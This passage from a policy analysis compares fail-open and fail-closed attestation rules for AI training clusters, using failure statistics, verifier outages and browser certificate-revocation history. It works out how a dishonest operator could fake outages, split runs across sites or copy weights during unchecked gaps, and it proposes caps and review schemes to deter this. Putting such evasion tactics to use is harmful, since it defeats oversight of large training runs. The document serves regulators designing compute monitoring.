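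If an official had phoned the verification company on Wednesday morning and confirmed the billing error, the regulator could have extended the grace period and kept the training job running. The job ran from 09:00 to 16:00 that day with no fresh result, and a dishonest operator could have run one for the same seven hours.

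## How often honest clusters would be halted, and at what cost

The cluster in that example had a firmware mismatch and a long outage in the same week. The main objection to failing closed is that it would be very disruptive if honest clusters often had such problems. Operators have published a lot about how often their clusters stop for other reasons. This helps in judging how much false halts would matter, because one more 15-minute stop matters less in a cluster that already stops a dozen times a day.

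### Clusters already stop several times a day

Large clusters fail often because they have so many parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that passes data between GPUs, cites an estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if the cables between servers and network switches lasted five years on average.

Some of the most detailed public data come from Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two of the company's clusters, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million hours of GPU time. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and the smaller one had 2.34, perhaps because its workloads were lighter.

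Any one failure usually stops a whole training job, so the average time between stops shrinks as the job grows. If a job uses $S$ servers and each fails $r$ times a day, the mean time to failure in days is

$$M = \frac{1}{S\,r}.$$

A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers. At the larger cluster's failure rate, it would fail once every 1.8 hours on average, and a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. Both figures are projections, because Kokolis and colleagues tested their formula only on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs.

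Real runs have done somewhat better than the first projection. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardware failed every 2.78 hours when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day but still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

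Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, almost the same as in Meta's larger research cluster and nearly three times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job. Newer clusters therefore do not always fail less often than older ones.

*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that maintenance cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster with thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. The operators fixed recurring faults and kept machines with a history of failure out of large training jobs, even after repair.

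Each stop costs the time needed to restart, $u$, plus the work done since the last saved copy. If the job saves a copy every $\Delta t$ minutes, it loses half of that interval on average, so the total cost of a stop is

$$c = u + \frac{\Delta t}{2}.$$

Restarts on Meta's research clusters took roughly 5 to 20 minutes. If a restart takes ten minutes and the job saves every ten minutes, each stop loses an average of 15 minutes, ten to restart and five to redo unsaved work.

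How often an operator should save a training job depends on how long each save holds up training. Kokolis and colleagues use a standard approximation for the best interval, $\sqrt{2wM}$, where $w$ is the time each save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures. With five-minute saves and a failure every 1.8 hours, the job should save about every 33 minutes, and each stop would lose about 26 minutes. With ten-second saves, the best interval is six minutes and the loss falls to 13 minutes. ByteDance's system saves a copy after every training step and slows the job by less than 0.9%, so a stop there loses little more than the time needed to restart.

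Thirteen hardware failures a day, at 15 minutes each, take up about 14% of running time. This is fairly high for a well-run cluster. The 32,000-GPU job lost only 3% to 5% of its time to about nine interruptions a day, or five to eight minutes per interruption. ByteDance trained a model on 9,600 GPUs for three months and lost about 3% of its time.

### One error per million checks

Suppose a cluster has $N$ chips, each chip attests $k$ times a day, and a check on a compliant chip wrongly fails or goes missing with probability $p$. Under a strict fail-closed rule, the expected number of false halts per day is

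$$F = N\,k\,p.$$

With 16,384 chips, hourly checks and one error per million checks, $F$ is about 0.39, or two false halts every five days. If each lasts 15 minutes, they take up 0.4% of running time. At \$2 per GPU-hour, the cluster would lose about \$3,200 a day to false halts and \$109,000 to the 13 hardware failures.

At one error per million, false halts from attestation would equal about 8% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. They would be about as frequent as the interruptions caused by faulty GPU computation (7.4%) or software bugs (7.1%).

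The error rate at which false halts match hardware failures doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, because both grow in proportion to it. It does depend on how reliable the hardware is:

| Cluster or job | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Failures per day on 16,384 GPUs | Errors per million checks that would cause as many false halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger research cluster | 6.5 | 13.3 | 34 |
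| Llama 3 training | 4.2 | 8.6 | 22 |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 2.3 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 4.7 | 12 |

Allowing as many halts from failed attestation as from hardware failures would be a generous limit, since it would double the number of stops. Petrie and Aarne offer a stricter limit, which is that their guarantee processor should not significantly burden developers. They roughly guess that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would typically be significant, but they would allow 5% where regulation requires the device and 20% with high-level support.

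The estimate was for added cost, but a cluster that loses 1% of its running time pays about 1% more for the same work. By that standard, one error per million is acceptable. False halts would take up 1% of running time at 2.4 errors per million and 5% at about 12.

The frequency of checks matters as much as the error rate. Checking every five minutes instead of every hour would multiply random false halts by 12, to almost five a day, and these halts would take up 4.9% of running time. Daily checks would produce one false halt every two months. A regulator who wants to catch altered firmware within minutes therefore needs a much more accurate check than one who can wait until the next day.

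Larger clusters lose more time per chip to false halts, because they have more of them and each takes longer to recover from. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. *SPARe* (2026), a proposal for training on more than 100,000 GPUs, treats restart downtime, rather than the work lost since the last save, as the main concern when failures become very frequent.

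### What anyone has measured

No one appears to have published a false-alarm rate for attestation across a fleet of data-centre GPUs. One error per million is an assumption, and the real figure could be a hundred times higher or lower.

The closest evidence comes from attestation of ordinary servers. Keylime, an open-source system, checks the software a server starts with and the files it opens later. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues showing that unexpected operating-system updates could make honest machines fail Keylime's checks. Automatically updated policies reduce the problem. The paper gives no failure rate, and a rate for general-purpose servers might not apply to GPU servers, since a training server's software changes less often.

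Bugs in Keylime itself have also caused false failures. A Red Hat bug report describes honest systems failing attestation when they accessed several measured files in quick succession. Version 6.5.2 fixed the bug.

IBM has used Keylime in its cloud since at least 2021. Peters and Almasi (2021) report that hardware there has to pass attestation before it runs any customer's work, and that the checks continue during normal operation. This shows that a large provider found continuous attestation workable, but Peters and Almasi don't report how many healthy machines failed the checks.

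*FAARM* (2025) describes a prototype that checks firmware on Mali GPUs, which aren't used in AI data centres. The prototype accepted legitimate firmware in all 50 attempts, which is reassuring about the design but gives almost no information about rare errors. As a rule of thumb, $n$ checks without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $3/n$. Fifty checks therefore only rule out rates above 6%, and at 6% a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, each checked once an hour, would have almost 1,000 false failures every hour.

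Meta's health checks are a closer match in scale. They run on every server every five minutes and look for problems such as GPU errors and missing file systems. Kokolis and colleagues tuned them so that fewer than 1% of successfully completed jobs had a failed check, which they regard as a low false-positive rate. Some of those failures may have been real faults that the job survived.

Honest servers might fail attestation too often for a cluster to halt on every failure. A four-hour job on one server goes through 48 checks. If 1% of these jobs had one failure, the rate would be about 200 failures per million checks. At that rate, a training job on 2,048 servers, each attested once an hour, would halt about ten times a day.

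The missing error rate wouldn't be hard to measure. About 3 million checks without an error would rule out a rate above one per million, and a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, each checked hourly, would complete that many in eight days. NVIDIA may already have much of the data, since its Fleet Intelligence service attests GPUs daily by default. A regulator could require a trial period in which the cluster fails open and records every failure, then use the results to decide how strict to be. The trial should include a driver update and some reboots, because these are the most likely causes of failures.

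### Errors that retries don't remove

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they were, one retry would almost eliminate false halts, because the second check would also have to fail by chance. At one error per million checks, the chance of two in a row would be one in a trillion, and the cluster would halt falsely about once every 7,000 years.

But some errors persist. If a fraction $s$ of false failures would recur on every retry, the number of false halts falls only to about

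$$N\,k\,p\,s.$$

If a tenth of false attestation failures persist after retries, the cluster has a false halt about every 25 days. ByteDance's experience with other faults suggests that the persistent share could be much larger. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, restarting alone fixed 22.7% of failures. If retries cleared only that share of false attestation failures, false halts would fall from 0.39 a day to 0.30.

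The number of false failures may depend on how often servers reboot rather than how often they are checked. The rented H100 failed after reboots, and checking it more often wouldn't have produced more mismatches. If 1% of reboots cause a mismatch, a cluster with 13 reboots a day would have about one false failure every eight days. Such a failure would also do less damage than one in the middle of a run, because a server that has just restarted can be replaced before the job resumes.

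The formula doesn't work when a new driver has no published reference values. Every server that installs the driver fails its next check, so the error rate $p$ jumps from one in a million to one. The formula would then give 393,000 false halts a day, but a stopped job can't stop again. The time lost depends on how long the operator takes to go back to the old driver or obtain the missing values. If this happens once a year and takes a day to fix, the cluster loses 0.27% of the year's running time. The operator could avoid most such halts by installing each new driver on one idle server and attesting that server before updating the rest.

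One such common cause, a driver bug, was the main source of job failures on Meta's larger cluster in late 2023. In spring 2024, Meta added a health check for missing file-system mounts, and failures of that check became one of the main reasons for taking servers out of use. Over the 11 months, the cluster's 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. An attestation system could likewise have a low average failure rate over a year but a much higher rate in one month.

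### When the verifier goes down

A verifier outage affects every cluster that uses the verifier. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. NVIDIA's (2025) agreement for its attestation service sets a lower target of 99% in each calendar month, which permits about 7.3 hours of downtime a month, or 88 hours a year.

NVIDIA's availability target is a minimum, and the service may do much better. But NVIDIA doesn't count maintenance, planned or unplanned, or outages shorter than 15 minutes as downtime. It also measures availability by whether one status address responds without a server error, so customers' checks could be failing while the service counts as available. If NVIDIA misses the target, the customer's only remedy is a subscription extension equal to the lost time, rounded up to the hour, even if the outage left thousands of GPUs idle.

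Under a strict rule, a verifier outage of one second would be enough to stop a synchronous job. If 16,384 hourly checks are spread evenly, the verifier receives between four and five every second, so the outage would leave a few GPUs without a result. Retrying for several minutes solves this, so retries are useful even if they never correct a wrong verdict.

Longer outages may resemble an incident on 10 June 2025, when NVIDIA reported problems with NGC services, the online platform through which it distributes AI software. NVIDIA began investigating at 08:40 Pacific time and declared the problem resolved at 11:20, two hours and 40 minutes later. The status page lists the attestation, reference-value and certificate-status services as separate components. NVIDIA didn't specify in its incident report whether the problem affected any of them, so the incident isn't evidence of an attestation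 outage.

If attestation had gone down for those two hours and 40 minutes, a strict rule could have halted every cluster that relied on it. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have lost as much time as in four weeks of random false halts at one error per million. If a million GPUs had depended on the service (an illustrative number), the idle time would have been worth about \$5.3 million. A four-hour grace period would have prevented the halts.

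Longer outages are harder to cover with a grace period. NVIDIA aims to resolve critical problems within 24 hours of classifying them as critical, but says it may not always do so. An operator with a four-hour grace period can't count on the service returning before it ends.

NVIDIA's move to required access keys in August 2025 involved attestation, but during a transition period the services would warn customers about missing or invalid keys without interrupting checks. No public count exists of clusters that lost checks because of the change, and the warnings probably prevented many cases.

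For a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, these causes compare as follows under a strict rule:

| Cause | Assumption | Running time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures | 13 a day, 15 minutes each | 14% |
| Random false failures | One per million hourly checks, no retries | 0.4% |
| False failures that persist after a retry | A tenth of the above | 0.04% |
| A driver without reference values | Once a year, one day to fix | 0.27% |
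| Verifier outages | 99.9% availability | 0.1% |
| Verifier outages | 99% availability | 1% |

At NVIDIA's target level, outages alone would reach the lower end of what Petrie and Aarne call a significant burden. The objection to failing closed is therefore stronger for missing checks than for failed ones, unless the true error rate is well above one per million. Operators can also do more about outages, by running an on-site verifier with cached data or using a second provider.

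### Stopping one server or the whole job

These estimates assume that the job restarts within minutes while somebody examines the failed server. A regulator could instead require the whole job to wait until the examination is over. If that takes four hours, each false halt would take up four hours and 15 minutes, and 0.39 of them a day would use up 7% of running time, 17 times as much as with a quick restart.

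The job can restart quickly only if it has a spare server. ByteDance keeps spares switched on in a low-power state, with their software installed and their self-checks finished. It keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, based on past failure rates. A job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each needs four spares, which add about 0.4% to the hardware.

False halts would hardly change that number, because 0.39 a day is small compared with the hardware failures the spares already cover. But the calculation assumes that machines fail independently, and four spares would not be enough if a driver update made 300 servers fail at once.

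Without prepared spares, the operator can ask the cluster's scheduler for new machines and restart the whole job. ByteDance measured almost 13 minutes for such a restart on 1,024 machines when engineers were changing the training code. In simulated machine failures, using prepared spares was up to 10.87 times faster than a full restart. Salpekar and colleagues report that finding replacement GPUs could take up to five minutes when the system returned all its machines and requested new ones, and that keeping a few in reserve greatly shortened this time.

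If no replacement is available, the job has to shrink or wait for the server to pass attestation. If it waits, the operator loses as much as under a rule that holds the whole job, so an operator without spares may lose 7% even under a rule that formally stops only one server.

Training software can reduce the damage further by letting most of the job continue. Salpekar and colleagues divided a training job into groups of several thousand GPUs and gave each group a full copy of the model. When a server fails, only its group restarts. The other groups keep training on their own data, and the restarted group copies the current model from them when it rejoins.

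In a test with 98,000 GPUs, using separate groups instead of a full restart shortened the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. With a failure every 18 minutes, the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. Separate groups would also shorten the stalls caused by false halts. If each GPU is checked hourly and one check in a million is wrong, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 2.4 false halts a day. These would stall training for 24 minutes a day (1.7% of the time) with a full restart, or about seven minutes (0.5%) with separate groups.

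When one server is halted, a cluster that answers users' requests loses only that server's share of capacity. In a cluster of 2,048 servers, halting one for four hours removes less than 0.01% of that day's capacity. A policy for such a cluster could therefore fail closed quickly for individual servers, though not for a verifier outage.

A server that keeps failing can also disrupt other users' jobs. On Meta's research clusters, large jobs had priority and could interrupt smaller ones when they restarted. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. A server that passes attestation after each reboot and then fails again could cause a similar loop.

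Meta identified 40 servers with a long record of trouble and removed them, and the share of large jobs that failed dropped from 14% to 4%. If false attestation failures are also concentrated on a few machines, removing those machines would prevent many of the halts. This would be reasonable even if the cause were unknown, since a server that can't reliably prove its state is of little use in a cluster that requires proof.

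When a job hangs and the cause isn't clear, ByteDance's system may remove a whole group of eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues count the other six or seven as false positives and accept them so that the job can restart sooner. So at least one large operator already stops healthy servers on suspicion when it has spares and can restart the job at once.

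## What a dishonest operator gains if the cluster keeps running

Honest operators need leniency mainly when checks are missing, but a dishonest operator can make checks go missing whenever it likes. It owns the cluster's routers and pays for the internet connection, so it can cause an outage and then use it as an excuse for running unchecked.

If a cluster keeps running after failed attestation, a dishonest operator's gain depends on how much forbidden work fits into the gaps in attestation and on the chance of being caught later. (A forged pass would defeat both fail-open and fail-closed policies, because the cluster would keep running under either.) Nobody has measured the amount of work or the chance of detection for AI clusters. Web browsers had the same loophole for years, and the engineers who dealt with it left good records.

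### A check that the attacker can block

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to its encryption key. The signer is a company or charity called a certificate authority. If someone steals the key, the authority revokes the certificate. For a long time, browsers checked for revocation by asking the authority about each certificate through OCSP, the protocol that NVIDIA also uses for GPU certificates.

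If a browser got no answer to a revocation check, it could reject the certificate or accept it. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, called these choices "hard-fail" and "soft-fail" in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). They correspond to failing closed and failing open.

ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) describes how Langley ran browsers through a program that passed on website traffic but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only removed the mark it gave to specially vetted sites. Chrome 12 displayed a warning, which Langley suspected many people would ignore.

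To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic. A criminal might do this with a fake wifi network in a café, and a government might do it by controlling the cables into the country. Anyone who can do this can also block the revocation check. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it may work 99% of the time, but only when nobody needs it.

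Some attackers are close to the website on the network and can't block a distant user's revocation check. Soft-fail still didn't help much against them, because an attacker who controls a site can get new certificates for it from other authorities, and the real owner would have to find each one and have it revoked.

Langley makes an exception for signed programs. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program usually doesn't control the recipient's network, so a check that fails open still makes the attack harder. Fail-open attestation is similarly useful against an outsider who alters the firmware on a few servers but doesn't control the site's connection. It is far less useful against the operator, who can block a check without breaking into anything.

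Browser makers knew about the loophole and still rejected strict checking. Ordinary network faults would have caused random refusals. Hotel wifi often blocks everything except its own login page, and if that page uses a certificate, a strict browser couldn't have checked it and so wouldn't have opened the page. Strict checking would also have made certificate authorities a tempting target for attack, since knocking one offline would have taken down all the sites that relied on it. Langley's example was a six-hour failure at Verisign, then a large authority, which might have made websites reconsider using encryption at all.

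Chrome's developers decided in 2012 to drop most live checks for revoked certificates. A typical successful check took about 300 milliseconds and let the certificate authority see which sites people were visiting.

These reasons apply only partly to AI clusters. A data centre doesn't use hotel wifi, a regulator can require two separate connections, and training can continue while the verifier works on a report. The danger of depending on one service remains, and it is the main reason a strict rule would be costly.

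### Apple's slow server

A fail-open rule can also halt honest users by accident. Before a Mac opens a program, it may contact Apple to check whether the developer's certificate is still valid. If the Mac can't reach Apple's server, it skips the check and opens the program. On 12 November 2020 the server remained reachable but became extremely slow, as Jannone explained in *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020), so the Macs kept waiting for an answer and programs wouldn't open.

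The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) describes an outage that affected millions of Macs for several hours. Apple blamed a misconfigured server and a separate fault in its content delivery network, according to 9to5Mac's *Recent server outage reveals potential Mac privacy concerns*. The server misconfiguration also interfered with Macs' ability to store answers to earlier certificate checks. Apple seems to have responded by letting Macs keep an answer for half a day instead of five minutes, according to a developer quoted in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020).

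An attestation policy can avoid this failure by setting a deadline for each reply and treating late replies as missing. It is harder to prevent people from bypassing the check, as Mac users did during the incident. They found that their programs opened if they went offline or blocked Apple's server, and told others. They were honest and had a good reason to disable a security check. If a slow verifier held up a cluster, its engineers might well do the same, and an outsider would struggle to tell them from cheats.

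### Expiry dates and stored lists

In 2011, Langley proposed a better solution, issuing certificates that last only a few days. An authority could then revoke a certificate by declining to renew it. Nobody would notice if the authority went down for six hours, because existing certificates would still be valid. An attacker would gain nothing by blocking renewal, since browsers reject expired certificates without contacting anyone.

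The industry has adopted this idea slowly. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, certificates that expire within seven days have not needed a revocation service since a rule change in 2023. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, made certificates lasting 160 hours available to everyone in January 2026. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents them as a way to rely less on revocation, which is unreliable. They are optional, though, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* indicates that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days.

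The maximum lifetime of TLS certificates fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029, as DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* explains. In *Voting Period Begins*, Wilson (2025) put the proposal to a vote of browser makers and certificate authorities, arguing that services for checking revocation don't protect users adequately, whereas expiry dates and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable".

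Browsers can also store a list of revoked certificates so they don't need a live answer. An attacker can defeat a stored list only by blocking every update from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. Size used to be the obstacle. ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) estimated that a complete list would grow to about 300 megabytes within five years. But Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed list of all known revocations that updates every 12 hours and requires Firefox users to download an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's list is larger but covers only about 1% of revocations.

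With these alternatives available, live checks are disappearing. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly to protect users' privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). At its peak that year, the service had handled more than 140,000 requests a second. Mozilla planned for Firefox 142 to stop using OCSP for the most common type of certificate.

APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) expresses doubt that shorter lifetimes will help much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes, whether a stolen certificate lasts 90 days or 45. This objection is weaker for AI training. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI chips as thousands of chips running for several months, so a pass that expires after a day would cover only a small part of that time.

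The web combines fail-open and fail-closed policies. Browsers tolerate an outage while a certificate is valid and refuse the connection once it has expired. A cluster could do the same by letting each successful attestation last for a fixed grace period. But a certificate's expiry is enforced by the visitor's browser, which the website's owner doesn't control. In a cluster, the chips that would have to stop are in the operator's own building, so an expiry date restrains a dishonest operator only if the operator can't tamper with whatever enforces it.

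### How much computing fits into the gaps

The amount of unattested compute is easy to calculate. If $N$ chips each do $s$ useful operations a second, then in $t$ seconds without a valid result they do

$$C = N\,s\,t.$$

At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second each, 100,000 chips do about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day. If a rule forbade undeclared training runs above $10^{26}$ operations (an illustrative threshold), the cluster would need 29 days to reach the limit.

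Any regulator would investigate an outage of 29 days. But a training job can stop and resume from a saved copy, so many short gaps can add up to the same amount of computing. A rule that limits only the length of each outage doesn't prevent this:

| Rule for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Most unattested time in a year | Operations | Share of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 hours per outage, one outage a day | 61 days | $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 210% |
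| Up to 24 hours per outage, one outage a week | 52 days | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 180% |
| Up to 72 hours a year in total, in any number of outages | 3 days | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 10% |

The four-hour limit allows the most computing, although it looks the strictest. The annual cap would allow a single three-day outage, which gives an honest operator ample time to fix a broken cable but leaves a dishonest one 90% short of the computing it needs. The cap also doesn't require anyone to decide which outages were innocent.

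The lowest workable cap depends on how often innocent outages happen. NVIDIA's availability target permits 88 hours of downtime a year. A cap of 88 hours would let this cluster do about 13% of the forbidden run, which still leaves a comfortable margin.

The margin disappears if the threshold is much lower. With 100,000 chips, an operator could reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in seven hours, which is less than the yearly downtime of a verifier that is available 99.9% of the time. Under such a treaty, that cluster couldn't safely fail open unless an on-site verifier covered most of the outages. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 29 days to reach the limit, so it could safely fail open.

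A cap also has to cover all of an operator's clusters together. Scher and Thiergart warn that if an agreement restricts training, cheats may spread a run over many smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites have as many chips as the cluster above. If each site had its own 29-day allowance, together they could finish the run without any site exceeding it.

Counting chip-hours rather than days avoids the problem. A run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the assumed speed, wherever the chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method called "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. The limit would need regular revision, because faster chips and better training methods reduce the chip-hours a given model requires.

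A time cap doesn't prevent harms that take only minutes. For example, an operator who wanted to copy a customer's model could send a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes. A cap short enough to prevent that would be impractical for an honest cluster.

### When cheating pays

Later review can deter a cheat only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, $F$ the penalty and $g$ the gain, then cheating is unattractive when

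$$pF > g.$$

Suppose a regulator records 1,000 outages a year and has enough staff to examine 50, chosen at random. Even if reviewers recognise every cheat they examine, $p$ is only 5%, and the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain. If the regulator can also confiscate the gain, the condition becomes $pF > (1-p)g$, which only lowers the required penalty to just over 19 times the gain.

Penalties that large are hard to impose. If a hidden training run were worth \$150 million to a company, the penalty would have to exceed \$3 billion. The US shutdown bill's maximum fine of \$20 million a day would total \$580 million over 29 days, which would deter the company only if it expected at least a 26% chance of being caught. A small company might not have \$580 million to lose, in which case raising the fine wouldn't deter it any further.

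Reviewers will probably also miss some of the cheating they examine, because current records are much better evidence of what firmware a GPU ran than of what it computed. If they catch half of it, the penalty has to be 40 times the gain to deter cheating.

On the other hand, a cheat who needs many outages risks detection with each one. If a run requires 29 separate day-long outages, and reviewers examine a random 50 of the year's 1,000 outages, the chance that they examine at least one of the 29 is about 78%. The penalty then only needs to be about 1.3 times the gain. This is a good reason to limit the length of each outage as well as the total, since shorter outages force a cheat to split the work into more pieces, each of which might be reviewed.

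This advantage shrinks if reviews are poor. If a review detects cheating only one time in ten, the chance of catching the same operator over 29 outages drops to about 14%, and the penalty has to be more than seven times the gain to deter them.

#### Choosing which outages to review

Targeted review can raise the chance of catching a dishonest operator without extra staff. When the verifier goes down, all its customers miss their checks at once, and the verifier's records confirm the cause. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outages happen this way, and the other 100 each affect a single operator. If reviewers spend all their time on those 100, they can examine half of them. The penalty then has to be only twice the gain, a tenth of what random review required.

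A dishonest operator might then misbehave only during outages that affect everyone. But it can't schedule or prolong those outages, which would total at most 88 hours a year at NVIDIA's target, or 13% of the forbidden run. Reviewers could spend five of their 50 reviews on shared outages, but they would have only about a 1 in 180 chance of examining any particular outage, so most of the protection during shared outages would have to come from the cap.

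Another option is to choose outages by lottery, with longer ones more likely to come up. Suppose the 1,000 outages last 2,000 hours in total and the clusters are of similar size. If the chance of review is proportional to length, an outage of $h$ hours has a chance of

$$p = 50 \times \frac{h}{2000} = \frac{h}{40},$$

up to a maximum of 1. A 30-minute outage has a 1.25% chance of review, a 24-hour outage has a 60% chance, and anything over 40 hours is certain to be reviewed. If the cheat's gain also grows in proportion to length, say $g = ah$, the condition $pF > g$ becomes $F > 40a$. So a single fixed penalty, slightly larger than what a cheat could gain in 40 hours, would deter cheating in every outage of up to 40 hours. This method is also hard to game, because there is no category of outage that reviewers never examine.

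The regulator could set part of the penalty without having to detect cheating. It always knows that a check is missing, even when it doesn't know why, so it could charge for every unattested chip-hour above the cap. At \$2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips that went unchecked for 29 days would owe about \$121 million with an 88-hour cap. I think this charge would work better than a very large fine that a court might hesitate to impose on ambiguous evidence. The regulator would still have to add it to the penalty for actual cheating, or a rich operator could treat it as the price of a secret training run.

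### Operators who don't fear discovery

All of this assumes a covert violator, one that wants others to believe it is complying. An overt violator has decided that the gain is worth the consequences. For example, a government might announce that it is withdrawing from a treaty and disconnecting its clusters from the verifier. Its chance of being caught is already 100%, so hiring more reviewers wouldn't change its decision.

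Good records may be enough to deter an operator who wants to cheat in secret, but only a halt that the operator can't prevent will restrain one who is willing to cheat openly. The same applies to the physical tampering that Petrie and Aarne consider.

Under a fail-open rule, an overt violator with 100,000 chips can finish a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days. Under the graded policy in the hour-by-hour example, training stopped eight hours after the last successful check. If sealed hardware enforced that limit, the violator would get about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 1% of the run. If the operator's own software enforced it, the violator would remove it, and failing closed would achieve no more than failing open.

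Scher and Thiergart expect attempts to subvert an international agreement to be covert. If they are right, fail-open rules are less risky than the overt case suggests. A government that breaks such an agreement has much to gain from secrecy, because rivals who don't know about the violation won't respond with sanctions or their own training run.

A cap on unattested compute also limits how long a violator can stay covert. With an allowance of 88 hours, a government could complete about 13% of the run before the missing checks themselves counted as a breach. It would then have to stop or spend another 25 days finishing the run openly, during which other governments could respond. Whether that is enough time depends on what they agreed beforehand.

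A violator may also become more willing to be discovered as the run progresses. Someone who would never have started openly might decide, with two days left, to finish openly, because almost all the work is done and they may be punished for the hidden part anyway. Governments that plan to respond to an open violation should therefore not count on having the full 25 days.

### What later review can still repair

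Deterrence matters most where a review can't undo the damage. A review can undo some damage, because it lets a regulator correct a company's reported total, recover unpaid fees, or confiscate the income from a model that the company shouldn't have trained.

The model itself is harder to deal with. A regulator can order the company to delete it, but the weights are a file, and nobody can prove that no copy remains. The order is more credible if the site's outgoing connection was closed during the outage, because any copies should then be in one building. Even after deletion, the researchers keep whatever they learned from the training run, which might make the next one cheaper.

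If the operator has stolen a customer's model, review can at best establish who was responsible and perhaps lead to compensation for the customer. If someone has released a dangerous model publicly, or the model has already helped cause a disaster, the records are useful mainly for preventing it from happening again.

As with key release, a lenient rule can make a missing check more likely to hide a violation, because operators may cause outages to cheat. A trial period could underestimate how often missing checks hide violations, since operators would have a strong incentive to behave well while the regulator was deciding how strict to be.

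For training runs, the operator's gain depends largely on how soon reviewers examine the outage. If they do so within a week, they could discover a 29-day run with about three weeks left, and the regulator could still stop it. A yearly inspection might not find the same run until 11 months after the model was finished.

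## Who controls the halt, and how it could be abused

A regulator that discovers a hidden training run in time still needs a way to stop it. Whoever has that power can also stop a compliant cluster by withholding an attestation pass or an operating licence. More accurate checks wouldn't solve this problem, because such a halt would be deliberate.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA objected to proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch is a single weakness that could.

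The company's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain the keys and read what users had encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the scheme, and the back door made users trust it less.

The comparison fits only partly. Clipper was meant to give the government access to people's messages, whereas an operating licence only lets its issuer stop the chip. NVIDIA also warns about "secret" back doors, but Petrie and colleagues want their design to be open source so that anyone can check it. NVIDIA's point about single points of failure still holds, because a failure at an authority that licenses a million GPUs could stop all of them, while a fire stops only one data centre.

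NVIDIA adds that its GPUs run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. This overstates how far the danger extends, because the licence proposals cover AI chips in data centres and would not affect most of those machines.

The company nevertheless sells key release that fails closed. It accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", but objects to a control that someone else has wired into the chip, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. By that test, key release is acceptable because the model owner and the operator both agree to it, and an operator who dislikes the terms can run a different model on the same GPU. A compulsory licence would cover every model, and the operator couldn't decline it.

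NVIDIA's two positions are therefore consistent about consent, but less so about single points of failure. An outage at its verifier can block keys for every customer that relies on it. NVIDIA also controls the certificates that identify its GPUs. If it revoked the certificates for one customer's GPUs, every model owner with a fail-closed policy would refuse to send keys to those GPUs. NVIDIA could stop a lot of work this way without a kill switch on the chip.

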